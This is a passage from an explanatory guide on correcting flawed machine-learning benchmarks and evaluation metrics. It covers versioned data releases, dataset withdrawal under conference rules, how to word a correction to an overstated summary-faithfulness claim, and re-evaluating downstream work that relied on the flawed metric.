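3. They release the corrected data under a new version number, with a list of changes, and keep the old version available for audits.
4. They rerun the controls and the leading metrics on both versions, and publish the two sets of scores together.

The maintainers of FaithCoT-Bench fixed the description of their label codes 18 days after someone reported the mismatch. Replacing 250 summaries and having people check them would take much longer, so the warning should come first.

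If the makers cannot repair Benchmark B, they can withdraw it. Under NeurIPS's main-track rules, researchers should stop using datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except for audits or critical assessment. NeurIPS (2026) also encourages anyone who submits a new dataset to give it a persistent identifier, such as a DOI. If each version has its own identifier, readers can tell which version a paper used.

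### Correcting a published claim

The second team also obtained the AUROC of 0.97, so the score is not an error. But the conclusion that Metric A detects unfaithful summaries in general needs correcting. Metric A's developers could add this note to the paper and the metric's download page: "This score comes from summaries with inserted sentences. On unedited summaries, a later study found an AUROC of 0.55."

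How developers report that their evaluation method failed depends on where they published the paper. Journals can attach a correction or retract a paper. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no way to attach corrections, and nothing can compel authors to withdraw a flawed paper after acceptance. ICLR allows public comments, but few people see them. The ACL Anthology has a page for corrections. Elsewhere, developers can upload a revised preprint, though readers of the conference version may never find it.

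A correction should also reach the work that depended on the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a 2020 OpenAI paper on training summarisers from human feedback. It included a formula for how far picking the best of several samples moves a model's outputs from their original distribution. Later studies used the formula, but it turned out to give only an upper limit. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked whether the exact values would change those studies' results.

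The affected work would include any study that used Metric A to rank summarisers, filter training data or reward a model. The rankings are the easiest to repair if the researchers kept the summaries, which they can score again with another metric. They would need to re-evaluate, and perhaps retrain, any model trained with Metric A as its reward.
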